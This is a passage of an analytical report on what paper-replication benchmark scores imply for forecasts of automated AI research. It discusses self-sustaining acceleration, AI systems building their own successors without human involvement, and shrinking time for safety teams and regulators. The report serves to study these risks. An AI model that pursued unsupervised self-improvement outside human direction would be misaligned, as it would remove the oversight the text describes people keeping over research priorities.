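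In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

The first quantity compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. They estimate the third at 6.5, meaning a model gains about 6.5 ECI points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model that scores one ECI point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive.

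Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff said, each point was worth

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

which is below the threshold. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but seems to be getting stronger.

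The figure could be lower than 9%, because the fourfold estimate is probably too high and labor is only part of what research needs. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough, and the data behind it can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

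METR's November finding also doesn't settle whether progress is self-sustaining. If Anthropic's pace doubled once and then stayed at the new level, progress would be faster but not self-sustaining. Anthropic's computing power was also growing throughout, while the definition requires it to stay fixed.

The loop could also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some of the algorithms used to train a model. As those algorithms need less compute, the others account for most of the compute still used, which is Amdahl's law again. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. Code that uses a processor at 50% of its capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, so it might quickly make existing methods more efficient but do much less to find new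 ones.

Forecasts can change substantially when taste plays a larger role. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimated trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will surpass people. The model's probability of a runaway driven by improving taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this use of their trend naive because it assumes that TasteVal measures the taste that matters at leading companies and that a trend observed for less than a year will continue.

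### What a limited speed-up could do

A speed-up from implementation alone could matter a great deal, even if it led to no further speed-ups. At 1.8x, a company makes a year's progress in under seven months. If two companies start level and only one has the speed-up, after a year it is almost ten months ahead, measured at its rival's pace.

Faster research also leaves less time to prepare. If a company would otherwise need two years to develop a dangerous capability, a 1.8x speed-up leaves its safety team and regulators about 13 months. Cunningham and colleagues add that laws and institutions may fall behind when technology changes quickly, and that the costs of adjusting may rise with the speed of change. They have much faster progress in mind, but the same problems could arise on a smaller scale.

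A limited speed-up can also surprise forecasters. The thezvi newsletter reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set out in the company's safety policy. If she is right, a company can reach that threshold while people still set its research agenda and agents do most of the implementing.

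## What a replication score lets a forecaster conclude

Suppose a developer announces that its system scored 90% on a replication test. How much this should change a forecaster's prediction of when AI will do research depends on how likely that score would be if the system could do original research, and how likely it would be if it couldn't.

### Updating on one score

This illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that a forecaster starts out 20% confident that a system can do original research. If replication is close to a prerequisite, a system with that ability should nearly always replicate well, so the forecaster gives it a 90% chance of a high score. A system without the ability has a 50% chance. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system can do original research:

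- After a high score: 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 31%
- After a low score: 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.42 ≈ 5%

After a high score, the forecaster should still think the system probably can't do original research. A low score reduces the forecaster's initial confidence in the system's ability to do so by three quarters. A low score is stronger evidence than a high one because systems that can do original research rarely score low, whereas many systems that can't do it get high scores.

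Much of the dispute about replication is about the 50% figure. Someone who thinks replication only requires carrying out another person's plan would use a higher figure, because they would expect many systems to replicate well without being able to do research. Someone who regards replication as a good indicator of research ability would use a lower one.

| Chance of a high score without the ability | Estimate after a high score | Estimate after a low score |
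|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 3% |
| 50% | 31% | 5% |
| 80% | 22% | 11% |

Even if only a fifth of the systems without the ability replicate well, one high score takes the forecaster to roughly even odds.

### When nearly every leading model scores well

These probabilities change as agents improve. Suppose a high score becomes 99% likely for a system that can do original research and 95% likely for one that can't. A high score then raises the estimated probability that a system can do original research from 20% to only 20.7% (0.198 / 0.958). A low score would still cut the estimate to about 5%, but only about 4% of systems would get one, so the forecaster could usually guess the result without running the test.

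PaperBench Code-Dev may already be close to this point. All four models in Qwen's table scored above 80%, including the two that failed in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues. In December 2025 OpenAI could still cite PaperBench as part of its evidence that a model was below a danger threshold. Once every leading model scores well, developers will need a harder test to support that conclusion.

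The best agent in RECLAIM reproduced only 15% of the papers without code, so a high score on those papers would be more informative today than one on an easier test. But the difficulty has to come from something research also requires, such as supplying details that a paper leaves out. One CORE-Bench task failed because a download link was dead, and a forecaster can learn nothing about the agent from that failure.

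Published scores can also be out of date by the time a forecaster reads them, because outsiders can't run replication tests on unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had not released the models behind its recent acceleration, the latest of which finished training in September or October 2026.

### Which conclusions need a further premise

The table sorts the conclusions a forecaster might draw and lists the premise each one needs. A conclusion counts as unsupported when the missing premise is about as uncertain as the conclusion.

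| Supported | Supported only with a further premise | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| After a high score: the system can implement a specified experiment like those in the test, provided that evaluators ran its code and it hadn't seen the solutions in training | It can extend a paper, if it can judge results that have no published number to match | It can run a project without direction. This needs evidence that it can choose a problem and recognise a failing approach |
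| After a high score: a team can use it to rebuild earlier methods for comparison, provided that someone checks them against the originals | It will save researchers time, if directing and checking it takes less time than doing the work | AI progress will accelerate. This needs evidence that implementation limits the pace, rather than computing power or good ideas |
| After a low score: this model, with this software, is unreliable at such replications, provided that the grading was sound | It can't do original research alone, if replication is a prerequisite and the failures were its own | Automation is a long way off. This needs evidence that later systems will improve slowly |

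A Code-Dev score doesn't fully support even the first conclusion, because nobody runs the code.

It is plausible that an agent that can replicate papers can also extend them, but the main evidence, Faraday's success on invented variants of published experiments, depends on an AI judge that nobody had checked on such tasks. The inference is safest for small extensions. If an agent first reproduces the published number and then changes only the dataset, its starting point was sound, so a surprising result is less likely to come from a bug.

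Researchers can measure directly whether AI saves time, and good code doesn't guarantee that it does. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced developers down. In the follow-up, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have made no difference. METR thinks the true gain may be larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most tended to drop out of the study. People's own impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. In the later survey of technical workers, METR's own staff gave lower estimates of AI's benefit than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such impressions had been before.

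Many forecasts of rapid progress assume that researchers will hand whole projects to agents and then judge the results. These forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether an agent can run a project without direction. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their shadow evaluations closely match this arrangement. The two rejections are evidence against agents having this ability, but other evidence is more favorable. Kirgis and colleagues also describe an AI system from the company Sakana. Its developers submitted three of its papers for blind review at a 2025 conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. A system called Zochi had a paper accepted at a major language-processing conference, although people helped to prepare the manuscript.

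These successes show that an agent can sometimes produce a paper that reviewers accept, but they show how often only if the developer reports every submission. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one accepted. Sakana's system had one of its three submissions accepted, at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference.

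Replication scores are a poor reason to expect AI progress to accelerate, though it may well do so. Amdahl's law limits what faster implementation can do by itself, and METR's assessment of Anthropic provides more direct evidence because it measured how quickly the models improved. thezvi notes that a naive extrapolation from METR's finding puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the acceleration will continue.

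A low score describes only one system at one time. The best score on CORE-Bench's hardest tasks was about 21% in September 2024. A forecaster who concluded from this that reliable rerunning was many years away would have been proved wrong within 15 months. Likewise, the 5% in the updating example is the probability that the tested system can do original research, and it doesn't apply to later systems.

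### An argument from CORE-Bench to automated research

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses such scores as part of his evidence for a forecast. He estimates a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. He describes his evidence as a mosaic of many benchmarks, and says that each has flaws but the overall trend is what matters to him.

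His main example of progress at reproducing papers is CORE-Bench, where he reports that scores rose from 21.5% to 95.5%. He presents this under a heading about implementing entire papers, but CORE-Bench tests only whether agents can rerun a paper's existing code, and better software and corrected grading account for part of the rise. The score is therefore much weaker evidence that agents can build an experiment from its description.

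Clark cites other evidence that agents can do engineering. On an Anthropic task that asks agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four times. On PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small models to do better on other tests, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions made by the models' own developers.

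A mosaic can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose that each test has the probabilities of the updating example, and that the results are independent. Three high scores would then raise the estimate from 20% to

0.2 × 0.9³ / (0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.5³) = 0.1458 / 0.2458 ≈ 59%

and six would raise it to 89%. But the results aren't independent, because coding ability helps on all of these tests. If a forecaster could have predicted the second and third scores from the first, they add nothing, and the estimate stays at 31%. Clark doesn't make this calculation, but anyone who counts benchmarks runs the same risk. Nearly all the tests he cites also give the agent a target that somebody else chose. That is even true of his example of automated safety research, in which an Anthropic researcher gave agents a direction and a human result to beat. They beat it, although their methods didn't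 carry over to a full-scale model.

Clark concludes that AI can automate much or perhaps all of AI engineering. He doesn't claim that these scores show research ability, and says it isn't yet clear how much of AI research AI can automate. His argument about research relies on a separate premise. Most progress, he argues, comes from making a working system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. If so, even an uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly than one with new ideas.

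Clark's premise that steady, unoriginal work is enough supports more of his forecast than CORE-Bench does. Owen's interviews partly support the premise, since researchers described long hours of engineering and debugging. But someone still has to decide what to scale up and what a failure means, and the agents in the shadow evaluations handled such decisions badly. More recent evidence from TasteVal favours Clark. The best model beat the expert baseline at designing experiments, though none of its submissions counted as an invention. That result fits his premise, at least where there is a score to improve.

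Clark also expects a model to train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably on a small scale before any leading company does it with its best model. This nearer-term prediction would be a better test of his view than another replication score.

### Forecasting coding and taste separately

Some forecasters treat engineering and research ability as separate inputs instead of inferring one directly from the other. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when coding will be fully automated, a milestone called the Automated Coder, and when superintelligence will arrive, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. To get from the first milestone to the second, AI must also take over research taste. In such a model, a replication score is evidence about when coding will be automated, but it is little help in estimating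 how long superintelligence will take after that.

Even the first date depends heavily on other assumptions, including one about the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that one setting, for whether the horizon's growth keeps speeding up, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model avoids this by using fewer assumptions, but it doesn't treat research taste and software engineering as separate skills, so it can't represent an agent that codes very well but chooses poor experiments. Replication scores are hard to interpret because such an agent is possible.

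In the AI Futures Model, the pace of AI progress after coding is automated depends strongly on how quickly AI's research taste improves. If taste improves faster than new advances become harder to find, the result is a *taste-only singularity*, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research arrive sooner than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling makes the next one twice as hard. If taste also improves 2.5-fold, the next doubling takes 2/2.5, or 80%, as long. If taste improves only 1.6-fold, the next doubling takes 2/1.6, or 125%, as long, and progress slows.

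Forecasters have had to rely on judgment to set how fast taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn instead used the trend they measured in TasteVal. They ran 10,000 simulations, starting from settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, had chosen in August 2026. Points refer to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Points needed to double taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
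| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

These extrapolations, which Jaffe and Sherburn call naive, assume that the parts of taste the two didn't measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve as fast as the parts they did. If problem choice improves more slowly, the extrapolations are upper bounds. TasteVal measures more of research than replication tests do, but the forecast still depends on problem choice, which both leave out.

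The trend is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's figure of about 8. The TasteVal data are therefore compatible with the original setting, although they suggest a faster rate.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tried their trend in the economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, who had found AI's help too weak to make progress self-sustaining but had not yet included taste. Better taste makes each hour of experimental computing yield more, and at TasteVal's rate this adds ln 2 / 4.6, or about 0.15, per point. Progress would then sustain itself across most of the range they consider plausible for how much research gains from more capable AI researchers. However, this assumes that AI directs every experiment and that no research spending goes to people. If people still receive a third of the spending, progress sustains itself only in the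 upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the spending. A replication score can't show that a company is near full automation of this kind, because the agent being tested never has to choose which project to fund.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their agents

Developers also distinguish between carrying out research tasks and directing them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days.

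Replicating a paper is a task of this kind. In the PaperBench comparison, even the best human attempts were far from finished after 48 hours. A high score on a full replication test is therefore good evidence for OpenAI's claim. The test is also harder than the job in one respect, because an agent in PaperBench gets no help once it has started. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

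People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system, although by mid-August 2026 agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organization. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which covers deciding what to work on, designing, building, running and analysing experiments, and communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of their output.

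That fraction is weaker evidence than it may appear, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision to drop a project can take far fewer tokens than the code for one experiment. Owen's participants likewise spent little time on planning but thought it extremely important. OpenAI's direct statement about who sets priorities is better evidence, although outsiders can't check it.

A perfect replication score wouldn't show that OpenAI had reached its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system could still be only an intern in OpenAI's sense, since the replicated papers would have defined all of its tasks.

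Anthropic grades its models' contribution more finely. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's measured AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, collaborates | Large portions of a task under close human direction | About 65% |
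| AL4, leads | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, autonomous | Finds a problem, works out what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |

The 26% comes directly from Mint. The AL3 figure is what remains of the "more than 90%" of work that Anthropic places at AL3 or above. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

Anthropic's index grades how much of a task Claude does, not how quickly the task gets done, although Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. Claude could lead a task that still takes as long as before, because a person has to check the work. The grades are also open to doubt. Anthropic derived them from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's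 *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

A replicating agent works without a supervisor, as a system at AL5 would, but it starts with an entire paper, which is far more guidance than the high-level prompt of AL4. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model could reach AL4 on tasks that consist of building and running experiments. It is almost no evidence about AL5, where the system must first find the problem. A developer could get closer to measuring AL4 by giving the agent only a paper's question and central idea and seeing how far its score falls.
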